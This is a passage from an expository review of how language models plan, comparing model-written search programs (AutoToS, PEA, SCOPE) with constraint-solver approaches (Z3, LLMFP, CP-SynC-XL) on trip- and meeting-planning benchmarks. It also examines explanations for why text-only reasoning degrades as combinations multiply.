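The paper's abstract claims 100% accuracy in every domain, but more precisely, most models reached 100% in at least one of their five trials. Cao and colleagues could identify that trial because they had a way to check the plans. For a user who doesn't, the average across trials is a better guide to expected accuracy, though it leaves out trials in which the code never passed the tests.

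Code from the same model can vary a lot between attempts. Cao and colleagues ran one set of five trials with the partial soundness test and another set without it. Conditions in the two sets were the same until the model received feedback, but GPT-4o's first drafts for Blocksworld, written before any feedback, solved 52% of the tasks on average in one set and 100% in the other.

The partial soundness test made the largest difference in Sokoban. Without it, Llama 3.1 70B wrote a successor function that let the player and the boxes move onto squares occupied by other boxes. The function passed the remaining tests, but the program solved none of the 11 puzzles. With a rule that no two objects may share a square, the average rose to 82%, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 0% to 97%.

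AutoToS needed about as few model calls as Thought of Search did with a human expert. GPT-4o made between 2.0 and 5.8 calls per domain on average, where two is the minimum. Cao and colleagues note that passing the tests does not prove the code is sound or complete, so they checked every solution separately.

### Predicate-Enumeration-Aggregation

A program can generate complete candidate plans and test each one, rather than building a plan step by step. In Wang and colleagues' method, Predicate-Enumeration-Aggregation (PEA), the model writes three functions. The enumeration function generates candidates, and the predicate function tests whether a candidate solves the problem. The aggregation function runs the other two and combines the results, for example by returning the first candidate that passes. Before using the program, the system tests it on one example with a known answer. The model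 has up to ten attempts to write code that passes, but usually needs fewer than three.

The method solved all the test problems in three of the four areas Wang and colleagues studied, even with GPT-4o. The table compares it with chain-of-thought. The satisfiability task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. The Blocksworld tasks required a plan with the lowest possible cost.

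| Task | Problems | PEA, GPT-4o | PEA, o1 | Chain-of-thought, GPT-4o | Chain-of-thought, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability (harder formulas) | 199 | 199 | 199 | 2 | 124 |
| Game of 24 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 60 |
| Blocksworld | 500 | 500 | 500 | 115 | 452 |
| Logistics | 285 | 78 | 285 | 44 | 205 |

Of the 199 formulas, 27 had no solution. The programs identified all 27 because they could try every combination of values. Chain-of-thought with o1 identified 24. But o1 is an early reasoning model, so the gap in the table may well be smaller with current models.

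The logistics tasks, which involve moving packages by truck and plane, had too many candidates for a simple program to search. GPT-4o's program hit its 30-second limit on 207 of the 285 tasks. o1's program skipped candidates that could not lead to a solution, and it solved every task. The choice of model therefore still mattered when a program did the searching, because o1 wrote a faster search.

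PEA relies on people to describe how to generate and test candidates. For a new type of problem, somebody has to write this description before the model can write the code. For the Madrid trip, the description would have to include the travel-day rule.

### SCOPE: building a solver from one solved example

Goh and colleagues designed SCOPE to work without unit tests or hints written for each domain. It starts from one request and its correct answer, and has a language model infer the rest. The system consists of several "agents", each of which is a call to the model with its own instructions. Goh and colleagues trace the process for a ten-city, 21-day trip:

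1. **Formalization.** One agent divides the details of the request into "combinations", which the program needs to generate candidates, and "constraints", which it needs to reject them. Another agent turns the known answer into a structured list of cities and dates.
2. **Optimization.** Three agents then revise the two groups. The first removes the total length of the trip, because it is the same for every candidate. The second moves the length of each stay from the constraints to the combinations, because every city has one. The third adds the return direction for each flight, since nothing in the request rules it out.
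3. **Construction.** The model writes the combination function and the filter function, along with a "deliver function" that turns the chosen plan into a written answer.
4. **Refinement.** The system runs each function on the example. The combination function must produce a list that includes the known plan, the filter function must return that plan, and the deliver function must reproduce the wording of the answer. If one of them fails, the model compares the output with the correct result and rewrites the code. Its instructions forbid it to copy the known answer into the program.

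Refinement corrected a serious mistake in the traced example. The first combination function started each stay on the day after the previous one ended. The ten stays add up to 30 days, so its plans lasted that long instead of 21 days. The length given in the request would have revealed the problem, but the optimization step had already removed that length. In the known answer, the traveller leaves Edinburgh and arrives in Frankfurt, both on day 5. From this the model inferred that consecutive stays share a day and changed the code to match. The nine shared days reduce the total from 30 to 21.

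For later requests, the model writes no new code and only fills in the values. For the Madrid trip, they would be:

```python
combinations = {
    "cities": ["Madrid", "Dublin", "Tallinn"],
    "city_stays": {"Madrid": 4, "Dublin": 3, "Tallinn": 2},
    "direct_flights": [["Madrid", "Dublin"], ["Dublin", "Madrid"],
                       ["Dublin", "Tallinn"], ["Tallinn", "Dublin"]],
}
constraints = {"specific_days": {"Tallinn": [6, 7]}}
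```

In the traced example, the combination function also checks the flights, so here it would return only the two orders that fit them. The filter function then picks the plan with a stay in Tallinn during the workshop, and the deliver function writes it out as an itinerary.

SCOPE's first agent also decides whether the filter function should return any valid plan or compare all valid plans and return the best one, as meeting tasks require.

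Goh and colleagues argue that filling in a program's values leaves less room for error than reasoning about a whole plan. It also takes less text. On TravelPlanner, GPT-4o averaged 177 tokens per request with SCOPE and 448 with chain-of-thought. But each program works for only one type of problem, and the example it is written from has to include every kind of constraint that later requests will contain.

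### Removing parts of SCOPE

Goh and colleagues removed the steps one at a time to find out which ones mattered. The table shows the percentage of requests each version solved with GPT-4o.

| Version | TravelPlanner | Trip Planning | Meeting Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCOPE | 93.1 | 87.1 | 100 |
| Without formalization | 25.2 | 13.3 | 100 |
| Without optimization | 53.6 | 0.0 | 56.4 |
| Without refinement | 93.1 | 0.0 | 56.2 |

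The full version did far better on TravelPlanner than chain-of-thought with the same model, though newer models have nearly closed this gap.

Without refinement, the score for Trip Planning fell from 87.1% to zero. The mistake in the traced example would be enough to explain this, because every trip in the benchmark has at least three cities, and a program that never lets two stays share a day gets the dates wrong every time. Removing refinement made no difference on TravelPlanner, probably because the model was given the eight rules in writing and did not have to infer them from an example.

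Optimization mattered in all three tasks, but for different reasons. In Trip Planning, unnecessary details led the model to write a combination function that produced no valid plans. In Meeting Planning, the program lacked information it needed. In TravelPlanner, there were too many candidates to list, so the program tried only a random sample.

These figures are less certain than they look, because Goh and colleagues report only one result for each version. AutoToS showed that programs written by the same model can differ considerably from one attempt to the next, so a second build without refinement might have got the dates right by chance.

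Goh and colleagues also compared SCOPE with PEA. Using GPT-4o, PEA solved every meeting task, 53.1% of the TravelPlanner requests and none of the trip-planning tasks. With GPT-5, it scored 100%, 53.7% and zero. Since a much stronger model barely changed the results, the limits probably came from the human-written instructions rather than from the model's coding.

Thought of Search did badly in the same study. Goh and colleagues gave the model an example but no expert corrections, to test what models could do without human hints. GPT-4o's programs solved 12.5% of the trips and none of the TravelPlanner requests, and GPT-5's programs solved none of either. A single mistake in a program written for a whole benchmark can make every plan wrong, while a mistake made when reasoning in text usually affects one plan.

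## The case for leaving the search to a tested constraint solver

A model-written search program can get the conditions wrong, for example by leaving out the travel-day rule. Its search can also fail even when every condition is right. Suppose a program for the Madrid trip starts in the first city on its list, always takes the first available flight and never goes back to try another. If the list begins with Dublin, the program may choose a flight to Madrid, find no onward flight to Tallinn and report that the trip is impossible.

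To remove this second source of error, supporters of constraint solvers would have the language model state only the variables, the constraints and, where some valid plans are better than others, an objective such as the lowest total cost. A solver that many people have already tested then does the searching. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends this division of work after comparing it with model-written search on 100 problems. It also advises separately checking any code that a model adds to speed up the search.

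### How a solver avoids listing every plan

A constraint solver works rather like a person filling in a Sudoku, a comparison that PyJobShop's *Introduction to constraint programming* uses. The solver tracks the values still possible for each variable. It removes any value that a constraint rules out, which often lets it remove others. This process is called propagation. When propagation can remove nothing more, the solver tries a value for one variable and propagates again. If some variable then has no values left, the solver backtracks, undoing the choice and trying something else.

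In the solver version of the Madrid trip, M, D and T stand for the first day in Madrid, Dublin and Tallinn. The workshop fixes T at 6, and propagation does the rest. Without the workshop, the solver has to try something. One possible run goes like this:

1. The solver tries D = 1, so the trip starts in Dublin.
2. Madrid and Tallinn cannot also come first, so the traveller must reach each of them by a flight from Dublin. The stay in Dublin lasts three days, which gives M = 3 and T = 3.
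3. The traveller cannot arrive in two cities on the same day. The solver undoes D = 1 and records that D is never 1.
4. The solver tries M = 1. Tallinn now has to follow Dublin, and Dublin has to follow Madrid. This gives D = 4 and T = 6, which is a valid plan.

One contradiction ruled out both orders that start in Dublin. SAS's *The Constraint Programming Solver* notes that without propagation, the technique amounts to generating candidates and testing them, as an enumerate-and-filter program does.

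The record made in step 3 matters more in larger problems. *Unsatisfiable Cores and Lower Bounding for Constraint Programming* (2015) describes how a solver traces a failure back to the choices that caused it and adds a new constraint so that it does not repeat the search. Suppose the traveller also needs a hotel in Tallinn, and the solver picked one of 20 hotels before it tried D = 1. The contradiction does not depend on the hotel, so the solver can jump back past that choice and will never try Dublin first with the other 19 hotels. A simple enumerate-and-filter program would test both Dublin-first orders with all 20.

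CP-SAT, a free solver in Google's OR-Tools software, combines propagation with this kind of learning. Even with both techniques, the worst-case solving time grows exponentially with the number of variables. But many practical problems have constraints that eliminate large groups of candidates early.

### What "no solution" proves

If the Tallinn workshop fell on days 3 and 4, T would be 3. Tallinn could not come first, so it would have to follow Dublin, which gives D = 1. Madrid would have to start on day 1 or day 3, but Dublin and Tallinn already start on those days. These steps rule out all six orders, which proves that no plan exists. If a solver runs out of time, however, its result doesn't show whether a plan exists.

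The answer also depends on the solver working correctly. Anyone can check a plan against the constraints, but when the solver reports that no plan exists, there is nothing to check. Some solvers therefore write a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. According to *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving* (2025), the main tracks of the annual competition for satisfiability solvers have required such proofs for several years.

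*LeanCSP* (Manrique and Szeider, 2026) goes further by checking solvers' answers in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. A bug in the solver can then make the check fail, but it cannot produce a false guarantee. However, the guarantee covers only the constraints as written in Lean. A proof that the Madrid trip is impossible would be useless to the traveller if the model had left out the travel-day rule.

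Such errors can be hard to find by testing. Manrique and Szeider give the example of dividing the numbers from 1 to n into three groups so that no group contains two numbers and their sum. To save time, people often add a constraint that skips solutions equivalent to ones already covered. One plausible constraint of this type leaves at least one solution for every n up to 12. At n = 13 it eliminates every solution, and the solver wrongly certifies that none exists. Lean rejects the constraint because nobody can prove that it is harmless.

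### TravelPlanner with Z3

Hao and colleagues tested this approach on TravelPlanner with the solver Z3. The language model first turns a request into plain-language steps, such as creating a variable for each departure date and setting the first departure to the first day. It then turns each step into Python code that looks up flights, hotels and other records and passes the constraints to Z3.

People did much of the preparation. The prompts contain three requests from the training set with human-written steps, and human-written code for nearly all of those steps. The model has to adapt these patterns to new requests. The table shows the results for the 1,000 test requests. Fidelity, calculated from the other two columns, is the share of returned solutions that pass an independent check, here the benchmark's own scoring.

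| Model | Returned a plan (%) | Valid plan (%) | Fidelity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.4 | 93.9 | 98.4 |
| GPT-4 | 91.5 | 90.2 | 98.6 |
| Mistral Large | 69.9 | 67.8 | 97.0 |

Even the weakest model rarely returned an invalid plan. In most failures, the system returned no plan at all, which a traveller would notice at once. GPT-4's score rose to 97.0% when it first summarized each request in a fixed format. Hao and colleagues left this step out of the main comparison because explaining the format could give the model extra information about the task.

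Without a solver, GPT-4 produced valid plans for 4.4% of the same requests. On the smaller validation set, o1-preview reached 10.0% on its own and 65% in a loop with programs that checked its plans. Text-only reasoning has improved a lot since those models came out.

Only 1.3% of the requests reached the solver's 30-minute limit. The solver averaged 38 seconds on 179 of the 180 validation requests. GPT-4's score fell from 93.3% to 86.7% when another model paraphrased the prompts for each validation request.

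Hao and colleagues also wrote 39 test requests for international Christmas trips that no plan could satisfy, for reasons such as a low budget or the lack of a non-stop flight. Z3 identified the conflict, the language model suggested changes, and simulated users accepted or refused them. Some users would not give up a particular requirement, such as their choice of airline. Within ten rounds, the system found a workable trip in 78.6% of cases on average. Without the solver, the model had to give all its suggestions at once, with nothing to verify them, and the figure was 25.2%. A proof that no plan exists can therefore be useful to a traveller if it includes the reason.

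### LLMFP: no examples from the task

Writing the example steps and code takes time, and somebody has to know both Z3 and the task. Hao, Zhang and Fan (2024), in *Planning Anything with Rigor*, tried to remove this work with a system called LLMFP. It receives a description of the task, the relevant data and a request, but no solved example from that task. One of their tasks is to supply coffee shops at the lowest cost by buying beans, roasting them at two sites and shipping the coffee. The system works in five steps:

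1. The model lists the goal, the variables and the constraints, including any that the description leaves unsaid.
2. It records the details of each variable in a structured form, such as where its data comes from and which constraints apply to it.
3. It writes Python code that states the problem for Z3.
4. The system runs the code, and the model puts the result into a fixed format and comments on whether it makes sense.
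5. The model reviews the first three steps. If it finds a mistake, it corrects that step and repeats the ones after it, up to five times.

The first step asks the model to consider how each pair of variables is related, because a solver enforces only the constraints it is given. If nothing in the code prevents negative shipments, for example, Z3 can lower the total cost by setting a coffee shipment to a negative amount. The comment in step 4 gives the model another chance to notice such a result.

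Hao, Zhang and Fan tested LLMFP on nine tasks, which did not include TravelPlanner. Five were problems with many constraints, such as the coffee problem, and four required a sequence of actions, such as stacking blocks. A plan counted only if it was the best possible one. They report average scores of 83.7% with GPT-4o and 86.8% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the scores they list for the nine tasks average 82.8% and 85.6%.

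They also asked the models to write Python code without LLMFP's intermediate steps. In one version, the model could use any software, and in the other it had to use Z3. The table gives the average percentage of optimal plans on the five constraint problems.

| Method | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Python code, any software | 31.1 | 44.2 |
| Python code with Z3 | 2.7 | 62.4 |
| LLMFP | 79.1 | 80.7 |

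Requiring Z3 helped Claude but made GPT-4o's results much worse, so access to a solver was not enough. Most of GPT-4o's gain came from the steps around the solver. Without the structured description in step 2, its average fell from 79.1% to 56.9% on these problems, and from 87.5% to 0.1% on the four tasks with sequences of actions.

LLMFP still needs a clear and detailed description of the task, and real requests often add an unusual condition. Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, added single sentences to simple planning problems, such as a rule that whoever moves the red block must move the yellow block immediately afterwards. They tested four reasoning models, both as planners in text and as translators into formal languages, including code for Z3. The added sentences roughly halved performance in both roles. A solver can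 enforce such a rule perfectly only if the model has expressed it correctly.

### CP-SynC-XL: three kinds of program on the same problems

LLMFP's comparison used older models and few types of problem. Wang, Song and colleagues released a much broader test, CP-SynC-XL, in May 2026. It extends the 100-problem benchmark from *CP-SynC* (Song and Cohen, 2026). Those 100 problems include scheduling bus drivers, choosing warehouse locations and solving picture puzzles. Any valid solution is enough for 58 of them, and the other 42 require the best one.

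The original benchmark has one instance (a set of input data) per problem. CP-SynC-XL has 4,577 instances, many of them larger, with a median of 60 per problem. The published results cover only 2,565, because Wang, Song and colleagues excluded those that their own reference solver could not settle within 256 seconds. The results therefore provide little evidence about the hardest instances.

Three models, GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, each wrote three kinds of program for every problem:

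- **Plain Python.** The model writes the whole search, using only Python's standard library.
- **Python with OR-Tools.** The model states the variables and constraints in Python, and CP-SAT searches.
- **MiniZinc with OR-Tools.** The model states them in MiniZinc, a language designed for constraint problems, and CP-SAT again does the searching.

In MiniZinc, the Madrid trip looks like this:

```
include "globals.mzn";
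var 1..7: M;  var 1..7: D;  var 1..7: T;
constraint all_different([M, D, T]);
constraint M = 1 \/ M = D + 2;
constraint D = 1 \/ D = M + 3 \/ D = T + 1;
constraint T = 1 \/ T = D + 2;
constraint T = 6;
solve satisfy;
```

Each program had to work for every instance of its problem. Before the final evaluation, the system ran it on one small and one harder instance, and the model had up to four chances to repair it. These trial runs checked that the program finished and returned an answer in the right format, but not that the answer was correct. In the final evaluation, the program had 256 seconds per instance. A separate verifier checked whether each answer met the constraints and, where the problem asked for the best solution, whether a better one existed.

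The table shows the results for a prompt whose only requirement was a correct program. "Correct" is the percentage of all instances that the program solved, and "fidelity" is the percentage of returned answers that passed the verifier.

| Program | GPT-5.3-Codex, correct | GPT-5.3-Codex, fidelity | Gemini 3.1 Pro, correct | Gemini 3.1 Pro, fidelity | DeepSeek-V3.2, correct | DeepSeek-V3.2, fidelity |
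|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Python | 63.4 | 81.2 | 60.6 | 85.6 | 29.1 | 60.9 |
| Python with OR-Tools | 70.2 | 89.3 | 71.6 | 87.8 | 43.9 | 83.9 |
| MiniZinc with OR-Tools | 52.2 | 92.4 | 54.4 | 92.5 | 30.0 | 88.8 |

Python with OR-Tools solved the most instances with all three models, while MiniZinc had the highest fidelity. The rankings differ because a program can fail by returning a wrong answer or by returning nothing, and only wrong answers lower its fidelity. Out of every 1,000 instances, GPT-5.3-Codex's programs produced the following:

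| Program | Correct answer | Wrong answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Python | 634 | 147 | 219 |
| Python with OR-Tools | 702 | 84 | 214 |
| MiniZinc with OR-Tools | 522 | 43 | 435 |

Wang, Song and colleagues attribute the order of fidelity to the checks each program must pass before it returns an answer. A plain Python program can return whatever its search produces, including a plan that breaks a condition the language model coded correctly elsewhere. CP-SAT, the OR-Tools solver, returns only solutions that satisfy every encoded constraint, so a wrong answer usually means that the encoding differs from the request. The researchers audited a large group of wrong answers from Python with OR-Tools and traced every one to a mistranslation. MiniZinc also checks that the program uses each variable and value consistently, and rejects some faulty programs before the search begins.

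Two things make the difference in fidelity harder to interpret. MiniZinc programs answered far fewer instances, and if those were the easier ones, that alone would make their fidelity look better. Plain Python also lost points for valid but suboptimal solutions, which the verifier counted as wrong even though a traveller might be happy with a trip that costs slightly more than the cheapest. CP-SAT almost never returned such solutions, because it either proved its solution optimal or ran out of time.

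### Do models write modeling languages well enough?

One objection to using solvers is that models have seen far more Python than constraint-modeling code, so they should write programs in the language they know best. The MiniZinc results support this objection. Both solver-based methods used CP-SAT, but GPT-5.3-Codex solved 18 percentage points fewer instances when it had to write MiniZinc than with the other method.

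*DCP-Bench-Open* (Michailidis, Tsouros and Guns, 2025) found a similar gap on 164 problems. It compared MiniZinc, OR-Tools and CPMpy, a Python library that lets the user state constraints at a higher level than OR-Tools does. It tested each language model in two ways. In the first, the model had a single attempt. In the second, the model wrote ten programs, the system chose one that gave the most common solution, and the model then reviewed and corrected that program up to ten times. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

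| Language or library | GPT-5.1, one attempt | GPT-5.1, repeated | Kimi K2, one attempt | Kimi K2, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniZinc | 37.8 | 73.2 | 49.4 | 72.0 |
| OR-Tools | 68.9 | 88.4 | 64.0 | 82.3 |
| CPMpy | 70.1 | 90.2 | 66.5 | 89.0 |

Repeated attempts roughly halved the gap between MiniZinc and CPMpy for GPT-5.1 but left it unchanged for Kimi K2. Michailidis and colleagues attribute the gap to the amount of Python in the training data and to CPMpy's convenient ways of stating constraints. The training data probably matters more, because OR-Tools did much better than MiniZinc even though it makes constraints less convenient to state. *Text2Model* (2026) hypothesizes instead that MiniZinc's high-level constructs make it a good interface for language models, but these comparisons do not support that so far.

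Syntax errors explain only part of the gap. Song and Cohen observe that the MiniZinc compiler reliably reports syntax errors and models can usually repair them, but errors of meaning are much harder to detect. In CP-SynC-XL, most missing answers came from programs that ran out of time. A model can evidently write valid MiniZinc but formulate the problem in a way that makes CP-SAT slow to solve it.

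Better procedures can also partly make up for the lack of fluency. Song and Cohen had several copies of a model write MiniZinc programs, write separate programs to check the answers, and vote on which version to keep. On their original 100 instances, GPT-4o scored 78.0% with this procedure, up from 54.3% with a simpler method, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 86.3%.

But the reply applies more to MiniZinc than to solvers in general, since a model can call CP-SAT from Python. In CP-SynC-XL, models solved 7 to 15 percentage points more instances this way than with plain Python, depending on the model. Wang, Song and colleagues suggest training models to write MiniZinc more fluently, to gain its higher fidelity without losing so many answers.

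## Why text reasoning loses accuracy as combinations multiply

A three-city trip has six possible orders, and a ten-city trip has more than 3.6 million. Goh and colleagues found that text-only methods did worse as trips gained cities, especially with older models such as GPT-4o. Researchers have proposed several explanations. Small errors may add up over a long chain of reasoning, or the model may miss the one order that works because it cannot write them all out. It may also lose track of a condition or the current state of the plan, or run out of tokens. Predictions about newer models depend on the explanation, because a more accurate model would make fewer errors but still could not write out millions of orders.

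### Errors that compound

Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the plan. The chance of getting 100 steps right is then 0.99^100, or about 37%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same arithmetic to derive a formula for the longest task a model can complete. If p is the accuracy per step and s is the required success rate, the length is H = ln(s) / ln(p). The table gives H for a success rate of 50%.

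| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 99% |

A model that makes a tenth as many errors can complete a task ten times as long. A weak model can therefore complete only short tasks, but a small gain in accuracy can let it complete much longer ones.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, that every step is equally likely to go wrong and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues adopt these assumptions only for illustration. If a model with 99% accuracy corrects nine out of ten mistakes, only one step in 1,000 leaves a lasting error, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Planning offers many chances to notice a mistake. For example, a plan for the seven-day Madrid trip must contain an error if its dates run to day 9.

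Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, also reject the idea that every token is equally risky. They cite a measurement that only about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context, and argue that errors elsewhere usually do little harm. If only nine tokens in 100 could ruin an answer, each with a 1% chance of error, the success rate would be 0.99^9, or about 91%. But the paper includes no new experiments, and errors do more harm in an itinerary than in ordinary prose because almost every date depends on the one before it.

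Theoretical papers give different answers about how errors grow as reasoning gets longer. *Rethinking External Slow-Thinking* (2025) hypothesizes that the chance of a correct answer falls exponentially with the length of the reasoning. *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (2026) analyzes a simplified model mathematically and finds that errors can build up gradually, grow exponentially or stay bounded. Which of these happens depends on how much reasoning the model was trained on and on the length of its context, which is the text available to it while it works.

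Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task that requires no planning. They gave each model a list of words with a number for each, then named one word at a time. The model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. Most of the models were almost always right on the first turn. But without written reasoning, even the best open model tested, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time.

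Accuracy also fell from turn to turn, which the simple formula does not predict. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns to include a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors the record contained, the more likely the model was to make another. This also happened with larger models, but not with models that reasoned before answering. With reasoning, GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in a single response, and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432.

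By the formula, a model that completes 2,100 steps correctly half the time makes an error about once in 3,000 steps. Adding numbers is easier than planning a trip, but a model with similar accuracy per planning step should rarely fail on a ten-city trip from accumulated errors alone.

### Too many orders to write out

Listing every order for a ten-city trip would take 36 million tokens, even at one token per city. That is more than 500 times as many tokens as Corrêa and colleagues allowed Gemini 3.1 Pro for reasoning. A model reasoning in text therefore has to discard most orders without checking them individually, which is safe if it rules them out by deduction.

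The ten-city, 21-day trip that Goh and colleagues used to build their program shows how much deduction can settle. The request fixes the dates of five cities: Edinburgh on days 1–5, London on 12–13, Valencia on 17–18, Munich on 18–20 and Oslo on 20–21. The other five cities must fit into the two gaps between these dates.

1. A stay of n days moves the calendar forward by n − 1 days, because consecutive stays share a day. Frankfurt therefore uses up four days, Dubrovnik one, and Vienna, Budapest and Prague two each.
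2. The gap between Edinburgh and London is seven days, and the gap between London and Valencia is four. Only 60 of the 3.6 million orders fill both gaps exactly.
3. Dubrovnik has direct flights only to Frankfurt, Vienna, Munich and Oslo. Munich and Oslo come at the end of the trip, so Dubrovnik must fall between Frankfurt and Vienna.
4. Edinburgh has a flight to Frankfurt but none to Vienna, so the trip begins Edinburgh, Frankfurt, Dubrovnik, Vienna, London.
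5. Budapest and Prague remain. Only Prague has a flight to Valencia, so Budapest comes first.

The whole argument takes a few hundred tokens and leaves exactly one plan. Extra conditions can make a trip easier to plan by ruling out orders. The calendar would allow 720 orders without the London dates, instead of 60, and 362,880 with only the Edinburgh dates.

Difficulty therefore depends more on how many candidates remain after the obvious deductions than on the total number of combinations. The model then has to try all the remaining candidates or guess which ones look promising, and a guess can discard the right plan.

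### When the same model scores the branches

Tree search over text makes the model consider several branches before choosing, but the same fallible model scores those branches. If it discards every branch that leads to a valid plan, further reasoning about the remaining branches cannot recover one. The risk of this error grows with the number of cities. Suppose a trip has one valid plan, and the model wrongly discards its branch 3% of the time at each of ten cities. The probability that the plan survives is 0.97^10, or about 74%.

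Goh and colleagues tested five text-only methods on Natural Plan. The table shows the percentage of tasks each one solved. "Direct" means prompting for only the answer. There are no EvoAgent results for GPT-5.

| Method | Trips, GPT-4o | Trips, o3 | Trips, GPT-5 | Meetings, GPT-4o | Meetings, o3 | Meetings, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 4.9 | 78.8 | 83.3 | 50.7 | 70.5 | 89.3 |
| Chain-of-thought | 3.9 | 77.9 | 84.6 | 47.4 | 89.8 | 93.2 |
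| Tree search over text | 1.1 | 41.4 | 61.6 | 34.7 | 42.4 | 55.8 |
| EvoAgent | 8.6 | 5.4 | – | 10.8 | 40.6 | – |
| HyperTree Planning | 8.3 | 23.5 | 5.1 | 52.9 | 71.5 | 67.4 |

Tree search did worse than chain-of-thought with every model on both tasks. With GPT-5, the difference was 23 percentage points for trips and 37 for meetings. The tests covered 800 trips and 1,000 meetings, so chance cannot explain gaps this large. On trips, o3 and GPT-5 did about as well with a direct prompt as with chain-of-thought, probably because reasoning models write a long chain of reasoning before answering either way.

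Some of the low scores may reflect poor implementations. HyperTree Planning solved 23.5% of the trips with o3 but only 5.1% with GPT-5, less than with GPT-4o. Its scores on TravelPlanner were similarly erratic, so unsuitable prompts may be the cause here too. Exact-match scoring could also lower the score of a method that changes the format of the final answer.

The tree-search scores are easier to believe because they rise with each newer model, but they still depend on the search settings. Goh and colleagues let the model choose how many branches to create at each step and used a heuristic critic to select among them. In Yao and colleagues' experiments on the Game of 24, tree search did much better when it kept more partial solutions. A wider search might have narrowed the gap here too, but it would have required more computation.

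The gap may also have another cause. Yao and colleagues designed tree search for GPT-4, which seldom went back to reconsider a choice. Newer reasoning models often reconsider choices within a single chain of reasoning, and splitting the work into many short calls may interrupt that process.

### Conditions forgotten in a long text

A traveller states the budget once, at the start. By the time a model plans the fifth day, it may have written or retrieved thousands of words about flights, hotels and restaurants. *HiMAP-Travel* uses the term "constraint drift" for the idea that a model pays less attention to the original conditions as this text accumulates.

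When one model planned five-day trips one day at a time, 98% of the trips were within budget on day 1, 76% on day 3 and 42% on day 5. The proposed alternative uses a coordinator to suggest a budget for each day and separate planners that work on the days in parallel without seeing one another's reasoning. With this system, 91% of the trips were still within budget on day 5.

These figures do not show that the sequential planner lost track of the budget, because a planner that kept track of it throughout but spent too much in the first days would show the same decline. Spending can only rise during a trip, so if the figures compare total spending with the total budget, a trip that is over budget on day 3 is still over budget on day 5. *HiMAP-Travel* offers the loss of attention only as a hypothesis.

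The two systems also differ in more than the length of their text. The parallel system includes a monitor, an ordinary program that keeps a running total and rejects any choice that would exceed the budget. Removing the monitor lowered the share of fully valid plans from 52.8% to 43.2%, while removing parallel planning lowered it to 45.6%. The monitor, which does arithmetic the language model would otherwise have to do, thus contributed at least as much as parallel planning. Both systems used small models, with four or eight billion parameters, so a frontier model may drift much less.

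The running-total experiment better isolates the effect of long text. When Sinha and colleagues gave models a record with no errors, accuracy was still lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, although the task was the same and only the amount of text had grown. But the models in this test did not write out their reasoning, and the test measured simple slips rather than forgotten conditions.

### Losing track of the current state

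A model can remember every condition and still be wrong about what is true at a given point in the plan. The benchmark *LexiCon* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) provides many examples. Its program takes a classical planning problem, finds the shortest solution and adds constraints that only a longer plan can satisfy. It then translates the problem into English and checks the language model's plan with a validator.

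In one example, an agent has to reach a red ball in a building with four rooms. Without constraints, this takes four actions. The program then adds that the green door must stay locked, that the agent must visit room 1, and that a purple box must be in room 3 during that visit or later. The shortest plan now has 14 actions.

Three models failed on this problem in different ways. Two misjudged the agent's situation. OpenAI's o3 tried to pick up the box when the agent was not facing it, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to put the box down in front of a door, where there was no free space. DeepSeek-R1 ignored the request's condition about the box.

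On Blocksworld, o3's performance fell steeply as the number of constraints grew. It found a shortest plan for 76% of problems with one constraint, 30% with three, 26% with five, 10% with seven and none with ten. Each figure comes from 30 runs, so the difference between three constraints and five is about one problem.

These percentages leave out valid plans that were longer than necessary, which would be good enough for many purposes. But most of the models failed to produce a valid plan of any length for the majority of problems with ten constraints. Models without built-in reasoning usually failed as soon as there was more than one constraint.

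LexiCon selects constraints that force a detour, so a problem with more constraints also needs a longer plan, with more actions to track. The experiment therefore does not isolate the number of constraints as the cause. In the ten-city trip, the fixed dates made the search easier by eliminating candidates. Whether another constraint helps or hurts depends on how it changes the search.

Mantenoglou and colleagues also read the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The model divided the goal into parts, looked ahead and sometimes backtracked. It looked for one valid plan and then tried to shorten it, rather than keeping several possible plans open at once as a search algorithm would. This approach does not guarantee the shortest plan.

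All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Gemini 3.1 Pro has since matched leading classical planners on competition tasks, but those tasks did not include LexiCon's added constraints.

### Token budgets and "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple started a public dispute about whether reasoning models fail on large problems because they cannot reason or because they run out of room. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested models on four puzzles whose size they could vary. Two of these became the focus of the argument:

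- **Tower of Hanoi.** The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a stopover. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk may never lie on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution has 2^n − 1 moves, so eight disks take 255 moves and ten take 1,023.
- **River Crossing.** Pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

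The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each did well on small puzzles, but its accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size, which was around eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi. Near the same point, the models began to write less reasoning, although they were mostly far below their token limits. Supplying the solution algorithm in the prompt made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalize to larger problems.

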